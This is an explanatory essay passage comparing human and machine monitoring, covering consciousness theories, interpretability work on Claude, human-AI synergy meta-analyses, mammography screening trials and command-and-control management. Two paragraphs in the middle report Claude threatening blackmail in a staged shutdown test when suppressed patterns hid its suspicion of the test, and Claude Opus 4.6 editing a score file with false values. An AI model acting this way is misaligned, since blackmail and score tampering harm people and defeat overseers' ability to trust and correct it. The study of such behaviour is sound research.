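A large experiment has challenged workspace theory. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested it against a rival, using predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed in advance. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. According to workspace theory, the front of the brain should have responded in a sudden burst when an image disappeared, because the contents of consciousness had changed, but the researchers didn't find this burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues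 that insensitive instruments can't explain its absence, since the same areas responded strongly when the image appeared and other areas responded when it vanished.

A main prediction of the rival theory also failed, and supporters of workspace theory dispute the interpretation. The result counts mainly against workspace theory's account of where and when the brain becomes conscious of something. Its claim that the brain shares information widely, which matters most for monitoring, may still be correct.

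### Must a machine lose something because it is not conscious?

Even if people notice certain things because they are conscious, and machines are not conscious, it doesn't follow that machines will miss those things. Birds fly by flapping their wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. The argument from consciousness also needs the premise that nothing else could do what consciousness does.

Suppose first that people notice more because of access. Access is a way of processing information, so the question is whether a machine can do it too. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider wrote in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017) that machines still did mostly what the brain does unconsciously, but there is now evidence that some do more.

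Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments on the company's language model Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers found the pattern of internal activity that made the model more likely to say that word later. They call this set of patterns the J-space. When they asked Claude how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the pattern for "spider" became active, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

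After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the same change led Claude to give China's capital, language, continent or currency, depending on the question. When they removed the most active J-space patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This split resembles the division between automatic and conscious processing in people.

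Anthropic was studying its own product, though a researcher at Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on another model. Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space an analogue of the brain's workspace, but they also list differences, such as the model's lack of a body and of any lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues accept that some information in the model is widely available for reasoning and report, but want more evidence that it forms a single workspace. The findings don't show that Claude has experiences, but they do make it hard to argue that simply being a machine prevents a system from sharing information flexibly.

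Conscious experience can explain why people detect more only if it affects how they process information, and a machine might achieve the same effect by other means. Block compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer. The computer stops working properly without the water, but an electrical computer could do the same calculations without any.

Block thinks we know too little to tell whether machines could replace experience in this way. Someone could still believe that experience does something nothing else can do, but they would need evidence. Block argues that blindsight doesn't provide it. People with blindsight don't experience an object and also fail to use information about it unprompted, but they lack access as well as experience, and he thinks the lack of access is enough to explain the failure. The confusion in his paper's title is the mistake of crediting experience with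 what access does.

The argument has some force against simple monitors. An alarm that sounds when a heart rate passes 120 can't connect that number with anything else, so a ward that relied on it would lose what a nurse contributes. But the loss would come from the alarm's inability to make those connections, and a better machine might be able to make them. Testing what each monitor misses is more informative than asking whether it is conscious.

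### What is left for people?

Some reasons for keeping people involved still hold despite this objection, including the empirical claim that a person may notice that everyone is measuring the wrong thing. In the earlier example of the ward that published its number of falls, a nurse might see that falls were decreasing only because patients no longer left their beds. But the gorilla study shows that people with a narrow task may not notice what is outside it, so the nurse would need time and permission to look.

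Machines sometimes detect problems with a measure too. Anthropic describes a staged test in which Claude could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Claude never did, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail, so the test had been measuring Claude's suspicion of the test as well as its behaviour. The researchers needed special tools to read these patterns. A hospital could compare people with machines by staging cases in which the official measure improves while patients get worse, and recording who raises the problem unprompted.

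Caring about the outcome involves both kinds of claim. Whether a watcher who detects harm tries to prevent it is an empirical matter. In another of Anthropic's examples, an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that contained the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while the model typed the false values, but the model carried on. If the pattern means what it seems to mean, the model had the relevant information and did not change its behaviour because of it.

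People can also see a problem and do nothing, and training can change how a model responds. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, even when nobody interrupted. Whether patients deserve a carer who actually feels concern is a moral question that even a sensor that detected every decline would not settle. The answer may depend on experience in Block's second sense.

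Being answerable for a judgement is mainly a moral and legal matter. A patient's family may be entitled to an explanation from someone who can admit a mistake, make amends and face consequences. People who expect to answer for their accuracy show less automation bias, but the family's entitlement doesn't depend on that effect. A doctor who leaves some of the watching to a monitor can still answer for relying on it, provided the doctor had a real choice about whether to do so and enough information to choose well.

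## Do people and machines together monitor better than either alone?

Whether people and machines monitor better together depends on what the pair is compared with. Augmentation means that a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a nurse catches 60% of the patients who deteriorate, a program catches 80%, and the nurse using the program catches 75%, all with the same number of false alarms. The program has augmented the nurse, but there is no synergy, because the ward would catch more patients by acting on every alert without asking the nurse.

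Augmentation is the more useful comparison if the law requires a person to decide, or if nobody would accept a machine acting alone. A hospital that is free to choose any arrangement should care about synergy, because without it the hospital could use either the person or the machine alone, whichever performs better. People who recommend combining humans and AI usually have synergy in mind, but most experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can only detect augmentation.

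### What 420 papers found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers that compared people working with generative AI, such as language models and image generators, with people working without it. Some experiments measured accuracy, others speed or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}$$

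The two $\bar{x}$ terms are average scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small experiments. For measures such as errors, where lower is better, the sign is reversed, so a positive $g$ always means people with AI did better.

The average g for people with AI compared with people alone was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which is solid evidence that people perform better with AI than alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of the people without it.

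The AI helped people on average. However, only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, found much the same. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI, and found a g of 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two analyses share almost no papers, so the later one is close to an independent confirmation. The synergy figure looks worse in the 2026 analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

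The test for synergy is slightly harsh. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher in an experiment, and the pair then has to beat that higher score. The researchers could also use the results to see which of the two was better, whereas a hospital would have to know in advance.

The average of −0.35 is not a reliable forecast for a ward manager, because the experiments differed greatly. About 94% of the variation among the synergy results could not be explained by chance differences between samples. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out 8 unusual experiments from the 54 that tested synergy, the average shrank to −0.20. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from those that didn't. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results.

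The 2026 analysis also left out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so it doesn't cover early warning scores or most of the other monitors in hospitals. Few of these experiments can have resembled a night watch, since about 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options, with the case already in front of them.

AI agents did most of the work of the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three steps, and so did a second agent built on another company's model. The second agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but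 nearly 10% of all the papers could still have such errors. It is also reassuring that the result is similar to the 2024 one, for which the researchers did this work themselves.

### When the person has the last word

The average in the 2024 analysis combined two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

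Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both. The last column of the table is a calculation of how often at least one partner would be right if their mistakes were unrelated.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
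|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

On the hotel reviews, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. On the birds, they scored higher with the AI than the 81% they would have scored by ignoring it, so they must have had some sense of when to change their minds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways that might explain the results.

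A lack of synergy therefore doesn't show that people have nothing to add, because synergy also depends on how well their contribution is used. The people who read the hotel reviews may have noticed things the AI missed but still lowered the score by overruling it at the wrong times. A hospital with the same problem might do better to record the person's judgement and use a formula to combine it with the machine's output.

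People can also gain very little from an AI that performs much better than they do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. It also cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

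If this pattern holds, letting a person make the final decision will lower accuracy on more and more tasks as AI improves. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person may still be worth having if they prevent a few very serious mistakes.

The task can also be divided so that each partner does only the part it is better at. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g for synergy was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results for both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031).

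This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Teams of people and machines that divided the task did better than teams that didn't, but they may not have beaten the stronger partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also examined many features of the experiments, one at a time, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Ten independent tests of features that made no difference would have about a 27% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower. Experiments that divide the work may also have other advantages, such as more careful design. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for controlled experiments to test.

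The evidence on explanations shows why such findings need testing. Results from 2024 showed no significant difference when the AI explained its answers, but in results from 2026, explanations were associated with greater augmentation.

### Sorting mammograms

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a division of labour between radiologists and AI. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, though radiologists are in short supply. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

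The trial also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others have grown since. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

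| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI detected a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, which suggests that two radiologists read only about a tenth of the examinations. At least one radiologist still read every examination, but those with a low AI score could go without a second reading.

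Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", a figure other reports have repeated. The figure comes from 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

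The trial's main purpose was to show that AI would not make screening much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly meets this standard. There were also fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers with AI, but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. The largest difference was in aggressive cancers, with 43 with AI and 59 without, and a gap of that size would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

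The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but much of the increase comes from extra detections rather than fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. With AI, screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have gone undetected until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Earlier treatment may still have helped many of the women, but the trial can't show how many because it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

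MASAI is strong evidence for this division of labour, because it randomly assigned real patients and measured the whole procedure, including any automation bias in the radiologists who saw the AI's marks. It doesn't show whether the benefit came from the sorting or the marks. It also didn't test AI alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone. The CONCERN trial didn't test its system alone either, since it compared its icons only with usual care.

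*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, did compare AI alone with radiologists, using Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are far below MASAI's, probably because the study followed the women for 39 months and compared the AI with one reader, not two. In a simulation, replacing the second radiologist with the AI increased detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. But when the researchers tried the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough from the old mammograms that they had to readjust its threshold.

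This makes it plausible that AI alone would match a single radiologist, but people running a screening programme would want to know whether it could match the whole procedure, in which two people read each mammogram and then discuss difficult cases. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that AI has outperformed radiologists in reader experiments but performed about as well as they did when tested on records from actual screening.

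When the AI scores a cancer too low, sorting means fewer radiologists read the mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of one system on mammograms from women whose cancers had been found at screening. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of them and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the others would have gone to a single radiologist. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of women who later had interval cancers.

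Researchers have also tried using AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist was concerned. With this arrangement, the AI can't sway the radiologists' first reading, but it doesn't save them any reading time, and somebody still has to decide in the discussion whether to trust the AI's result.

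None of these studies can show how well people would work if the AI became unavailable. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which AI assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the Polish study described earlier, detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points after AI was introduced. If both figures applied to the same hospital, its overall detection rate would rise as long as doctors used AI in more than about three in ten colonoscopies. This calculation is rough because the two studies involved different doctors and patients, the Polish study could not establish the cause of the decline, and Margondai and colleagues cite another trial in which similar AI brought no benefit.

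### When the New York trading floor closed

An accident or emergency sometimes removes either the people or the machines from a monitoring system that normally has both. We can then see whether the combination was better than whichever remained. Synergy means that the combination is better than people alone and better than machines alone, so a single removal can test only one of these comparisons.

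On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. About 80% of its trading was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Designated market makers, who were responsible for keeping trading orderly in particular stocks, moved from the floor to remote work. Floor brokers, who carried out orders for clients, could not trade during the closure.

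Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to find out what the floor contributed. A simple comparison of before and after would have mixed its effects with those of the pandemic. They therefore used stocks listed on Nasdaq, a rival exchange with no trading floor, as a comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{NYSE}_{\text{after}} - \text{NYSE}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Nasdaq}_{\text{after}} - \text{Nasdaq}_{\text{before}})$$

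Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If a measure of trading costs rose by 14 units on the NYSE and 10 on Nasdaq, the estimated effect of the closure would be an increase of 4 units.

Brogaard and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, making trading more expensive. Pricing errors, meaning temporary departures from a stock's estimated value, rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). An early version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the largest effects around the auctions that set opening and closing prices, when trading is least routine.

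The floor reopened in two stages. On 26 May some floor brokers returned, but the market makers stayed away and the auctions remained electronic (NYSE, 2020). Market makers began to return on 17 June and could run auctions by hand, though they could not accept spoken bids (Markets Media, *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17*, 2020). Brogaard and colleagues compared the two stages to investigate why the floor mattered, and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

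Their method assumes that NYSE and Nasdaq stocks would have changed by the same amount if the floor had stayed open. It is hard to be sure of this for March 2020. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, point out that broken supply chains may have created more uncertainty for many NYSE companies than for the technology companies on Nasdaq. A rise of 2% to 6% in pricing errors is also a modest loss, which an exchange might accept if electronic trading were cheap enough.

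Hu and Murphy studied the same closure and found that the closing auction generally worked better without the floor. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or change a special kind of order until ten seconds before 4:00. The exchange published estimates of the closing price and trading volume, but left out the floor brokers' orders until 3:55.

Before the floor closed, the exchange had typically matched buyers and sellers for 56% of the final volume by shortly before 3:55. This rose to 84% during the closure and fell to 55% after the reopening. The gap between the estimated and actual closing prices also shrank by roughly a third compared with Nasdaq during the closure, then widened again. Other traders could therefore see much more clearly where the price was heading when the floor brokers were absent.

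One result favoured the floor. During the closure, the closing price moved about 0.04 percentage points further from the last price before the auction. Hu and Murphy doubt that the closure caused this, because only about half of the change disappeared when the floor reopened. They also found no significant change in how much of the move reversed overnight; a reversal would be a sign that the closing price had been wrong. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, published in *Management Science*, emphasises these reversals more and attributes them to large imbalances in the last minutes, when floor brokers could still place orders.

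The two papers mostly measure different things, so both may be right. The floor may have improved trading during the day while its special orders made the closing auction harder for everyone else to follow. Hu and Murphy suggest that the brokers' privileges at the close may help pay for the market makers' work during the rest of the day.

The floor brokers' advantage came partly from a rule that let them act later than anyone else, which casts some doubt on the idea that they simply noticed things that algorithms missed. Only about a quarter of the brokers came back on 26 May, according to Kolchin's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, but the special orders came back with them, and the matched volume dropped to its old level. This suggests that the rule mattered more to the closing auction than the number of people on the floor.

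The closure removed a place where people met, along with some of their privileges, but human judgement remained in the market. Investors still decided what to buy, and the market makers worked from elsewhere. The studies therefore show, at most, what people contributed by being together on the floor.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

The pandemic also left YouTube with fewer people to review videos. YouTube chose to let its software do more of their work and remove too many videos, rather than rely on the remaining reviewers and leave more harmful videos online, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

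Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. It had removed 9 million in the same months of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* provide the figures for appeals.

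| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

The higher success rate of appeals is evidence that YouTube was removing more videos by mistake. The reviewers had presumably been catching some of the software's false alarms. The doubling of appeals, which news reports emphasised, is weaker evidence. Removals had also doubled, so appeals would probably have risen this much even if the decisions had been as accurate as before.

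The number of mistakes is unknown. YouTube reinstated only 1.4% of the videos it removed, but people appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. If 5% of the other removals were also wrong, YouTube would have wrongly removed more than half a million additional videos. The number of harmful videos that the software missed is also unknown, so the figures can't show whether viewers were safer.

These numbers can't isolate the effect of having fewer reviewers, because YouTube deliberately made its enforcement stricter at the same time. There was no comparison group, and people may have uploaded different videos during lockdown. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, much faster than removals overall, which could reflect a stricter threshold, different videos or both. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* also records that in June 2020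 the company changed how it counted appeals and corrected some earlier reinstatement figures.

YouTube expected more appeals and assigned more resources to them, so people did some of the checking after a removal instead of before it. This saves effort because reviewers see only the disputed cases. But uploaders have to notice a mistake and appeal, and their videos stay offline until someone responds.

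### Wikipedia without its bot

In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied what happened on the English-language Wikipedia when ClueBot NG, a program that detects and reverses vandalism, stopped working. This happened four times in the first half of 2011, for between a few days and a few weeks each time. Other bots kept running, and volunteers continued to review edits, some with software tools and some without.

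While ClueBot NG was down, volunteers and other programs took almost twice as long to reverse bad edits. They reversed a smaller share of the edits made during these periods at first, but eventually dealt with the remaining bad ones. The bot therefore helped mainly by speeding up reversals, which reduced the number of people who saw bad edits. If 600 people an hour read an article, about 50 will see a false statement that stays up for five minutes, and about 100 will see one that stays up for ten.

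The evidence about cause is stronger here than for YouTube because the bot stopped and restarted four times, and any other explanation would have to fit all four outages. The main doubt is whether the bot tended to fail when Wikipedia was unusually busy, since the heavy activity might then have caused both the outages and the delays.

The outages show that people did better with ClueBot NG than without it, which is augmentation. They can't show synergy, because nobody has tested the bot without the volunteers. The bot alone would probably get worse over time. reframe[Tech] explains that ClueBot NG learns from edits that people have labelled as vandalism or acceptable, so without new labels it could not keep up with new kinds of vandalism.

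The volunteers lost time they would rather have spent writing articles, but they could take over because they had never stopped doing this work, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators would have been out of practice. A few weeks without a bot also can't show what would happen if it failed after people had left the job to it for ten years.

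## How do control-based and participatory approaches differ?

YouTube and Wikipedia both used people and software to deal with harmful content, but gave the people different roles. YouTube's reviewers applied rules that the company had written, while Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the articles, argued about what counted as vandalism, and reversed it themselves. YouTube's approach was control-based, meaning that an authority outside or above a system measures and corrects it to keep it to set targets. In a participatory approach like Wikipedia's, people inside or affected by a system help decide what to watch, watch it, and respond.

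### Five points of difference

Suppose a hospital wants to prevent falls. It might proceed in either of these ways:

| | Control-based | Participatory |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Managers set a target for the number of falls | Nurses, patients and relatives agree on a goal, such as fewer injuries without keeping people in bed |
| Who observes? | Inspectors, or staff who fill in a standard form | People on the ward, who also help choose what to record |
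| What counts as evidence? | Figures that managers can compare across wards | Figures, plus people's accounts of what happened and why |
| Who corrects errors, and how? | Managers tell wards that miss the target to change | Staff and patients try a change, watch its effects, and revise it or the goal |
| Who answers for errors? | The ward manager answers to the hospital's board | The people who took part answer to each other and to everyone else on the ward |

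In the control-based hospital, managers can spot a ward that has far more falls than the others, even if its staff think this is normal. But they may not find out that a ward met its target by keeping patients in bed. Managers in the participatory hospital are more likely to hear about that, though they may struggle to establish who was responsible when something goes wrong. Many hospitals would mix the two approaches, for example by setting a target centrally and letting each ward decide how to meet it.

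Either approach can use people, machines or both for monitoring. Under a control-based approach, people may do all the monitoring by comparing dials with limits that somebody else set. Under a participatory approach, villagers may decide together which stretch of river to monitor and install a gauge that texts them when the water rises. Evidence that nurses notice things instruments miss therefore supports keeping nurses on the ward, but not necessarily giving them a say in the hospital's targets.

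### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Advocates of shared control often cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby describes regulation as a game on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

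Ashby first assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. This means that if the regulator always responded in the same way, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. With $r$ rows and $c$ columns, the regulator then can't reduce the number of different outcomes below $r/c$. In logarithms, this becomes

$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R,$$

where $V_O$, $V_D$ and $V_R$ are the logarithms of the number of outcomes, disturbances and responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

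Suppose hot weather can push a storeroom between 0 and 15 whole degrees above its target temperature, giving 16 possible disturbances. The cooler has four settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. With the right setting, the room always ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, which makes four outcomes. In base-2 logarithms, $V_D$ is 4 and $V_R$ is 2, so $V_O$ must be at least 2, or four outcomes. No way of choosing the settings can produce fewer, because at least one setting has to deal with four or more disturbances, and these lead to different outcomes.

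The law concerns the number of possible outcomes, not how bad they are. A cooler that lowered the temperature by only 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees could also leave just four outcomes, but the room would be 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees too warm.

Some systems absorb part of a disturbance without any help. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome appear up to $k$ times in a column, which lowers the minimum:

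$$V_O \geq V_D - \log k - V_R$$

If insulation made the 16 disturbances equivalent in pairs, $k$ would be 2 and a suitable cooler could leave only two outcomes. For this reason, Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Its example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving randomly more often or less often.

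Ashby's law of requisite variety is about how many different responses a regulator has, not where it is or who runs it. A central computer that reads a million sensors and sends out a million different instructions has a great deal of variety, while a thousand villages that all copy each other have very little. The law therefore doesn't rule out a few planners controlling a whole society. Ashby encouraged the opposite reading when he suggested that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he added that the future would have to test the claim.

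A regulator also has to find out which disturbance has occurred. Ashby showed that its capacity to receive and pass on information limits how much it can regulate. This limit is a problem for a central authority that gets one report a month from each village, but better sensors and software can reduce the problem. Whether a central authority knows enough is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may change.

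Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, stress that enough variety doesn't guarantee good regulation, because the regulator may still choose the wrong responses. They also extend the law of requisite variety to problems of different scales. A single national education policy will suit few towns if each has its own needs. International trade is a larger-scale problem, and towns that each set their own trade policy can't act together when they need to.

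Control-based and participatory approaches involve a trade-off between local flexibility and coordination. Two heaters that are each on half the time have 2 bits of variety at the small scale and none at the large scale if people operate them independently with separate switches. If one switch controls both, they have 1 bit at each scale, because they always act together and can no longer heat one room without the other. Local control therefore suits disturbances that differ from place to place, while shared disturbances call for coordination.

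### How successful control can weaken a system

Holling and Meffe (1996) argue in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* that control can cause trouble even when it works. Managers who want a steady supply of timber or fish try to reduce the natural variation in an ecosystem. The ecosystem then loses resilience, its ability to recover from a shock and keep working in much the same way. After early success, the managers' agency stops research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling the system more efficiently. Industries invest on the assumption that control will continue, and they demand more of it when problems appear. A shock that the ecosystem could once have absorbed may then cause a collapse.

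American fire policy is a common example. After huge fires in 1910, the US Forest Service spent about half a century trying to stop every fire while it was small, according to Pyne (2023). Under one rule, crews had to control a fire by 10 a.m. the next day. Pyne thinks the policy appealed to officials partly because it was clear, but it failed as a universal strategy because nobody could abolish fire.

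Putting out small fires can make later ones worse by leaving more fuel. *Effects of Fire Suppression on Ecosystems and Diversity* explains that overcrowded forests suffer more during droughts, which allows insects and disease to spread. The dead trees then feed larger and more severe fires. In the Blue Mountains of Oregon and Washington, fire suppression led to an increase in Douglas-fir and true fir between 1941 and 1991.

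Suppression would also raise the share of fires that burn in extreme conditions, even if no extra fuel built up. Suppose 100 fires start, 80 in mild conditions and 20 in extreme conditions. Crews put out 76 of the mild fires but only 4 of the extreme ones. Extreme fires then make up 16 of the 20 that escape, or 80%, compared with 20% of those that started. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* calls this the suppression bias. In its simulations, the bias had a larger effect over a human lifetime than either fuel build-up or climate change alone.

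The share of severe fires is not enough to judge the policy. In the example, crews reduced the number of extreme fires from 20 to 16, so suppression did some good in the short term. It does harm overall only if it makes future fires worse by more than it reduces present ones. The simulations indicate that it does, but their results depend on the model's assumptions.

Holling and Meffe's account seems to fit some forests better than it fits shrubland. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a study of Catalonia, describes research by Moritz on California's shrublands. Moritz found that suppression had changed small fires more than large ones, and concluded that it did not cause large fires in the long term.

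Fire agencies could easily miss the problem if they judged themselves by the share of fires they put out. *Systems Thinking and Wildland Fire Management* reports that modern agencies extinguish the vast majority of fires, but suggests that losses might fall if agencies let more land burn. Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should preserve the important kinds and ranges of natural variation. The rule is hard to apply because people often discover which variation was important only after removing it.

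### A formal version of the argument

Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, combines Holling and Meffe's argument with similar ones by the political scientist James Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson. Cox breaks the result into four causal paths:

- *Enabling.* A powerful central authority takes charge of a system that it doesn't understand well. Its experts have great faith in planning, and local people have little power to object.
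- *Panacea.* The experts apply the same solution everywhere, including places where it doesn't fit. In Bali, changes introduced by agricultural specialists worked badly with the farmers' own methods of pest control.
- *Suppression.* To make the solution work, the authority simplifies the system itself. It measures and protects one output, such as timber, and neglects or removes other things on which that output depends.
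- *Lock-in.* People have invested in the solution, so they treat its side effects without changing it. German foresters who had planted a single species of conifer put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees that birds had lost. They also brought in ant colonies for schoolchildren to look after, but they kept the single species.

Breaking the argument into separate claims makes it easier to test. For example, a researcher could find that central plans often fit badly but rarely reduce resilience. Cox doesn't run such tests, and the three works he combines rely on cases chosen to illustrate their arguments, so they can't show how often central control fails.

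Another difficulty is that Cox uses "command and control" for a "problematically large degree" of centralisation and control, not for regulation in general. If a system counts as command and control only when its degree of control causes problems, then the claim that command and control causes problems is true by definition. To predict failure, researchers would need to measure centralisation before they know the outcome.

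Cox also describes a serious counter-argument, that a narrow target can protect things it doesn't cover. The US Endangered Species Act generally focuses on particular species, but a species can't survive without its habitat, so protecting the species may also protect the habitat. A hospital that reduced falls by helping patients regain their strength would likewise improve much more than its fall figures. A narrow target is most dangerous when people can meet it without doing what it was meant to encourage.

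The failures of central control do not show that its opposite would succeed. Without any control, people may overfish a lake because each gains from catching more, though all lose when the fish run out. Every overseer also has to simplify, since nobody can measure everything. Private companies can be as centralised as governments. Cox also cites studies of communities that treated the symptoms of a problem instead of its causes, as the German foresters did. He concludes that people who design oversight have to decide how much control to use and what kind.

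### Local knowledge and local monitors

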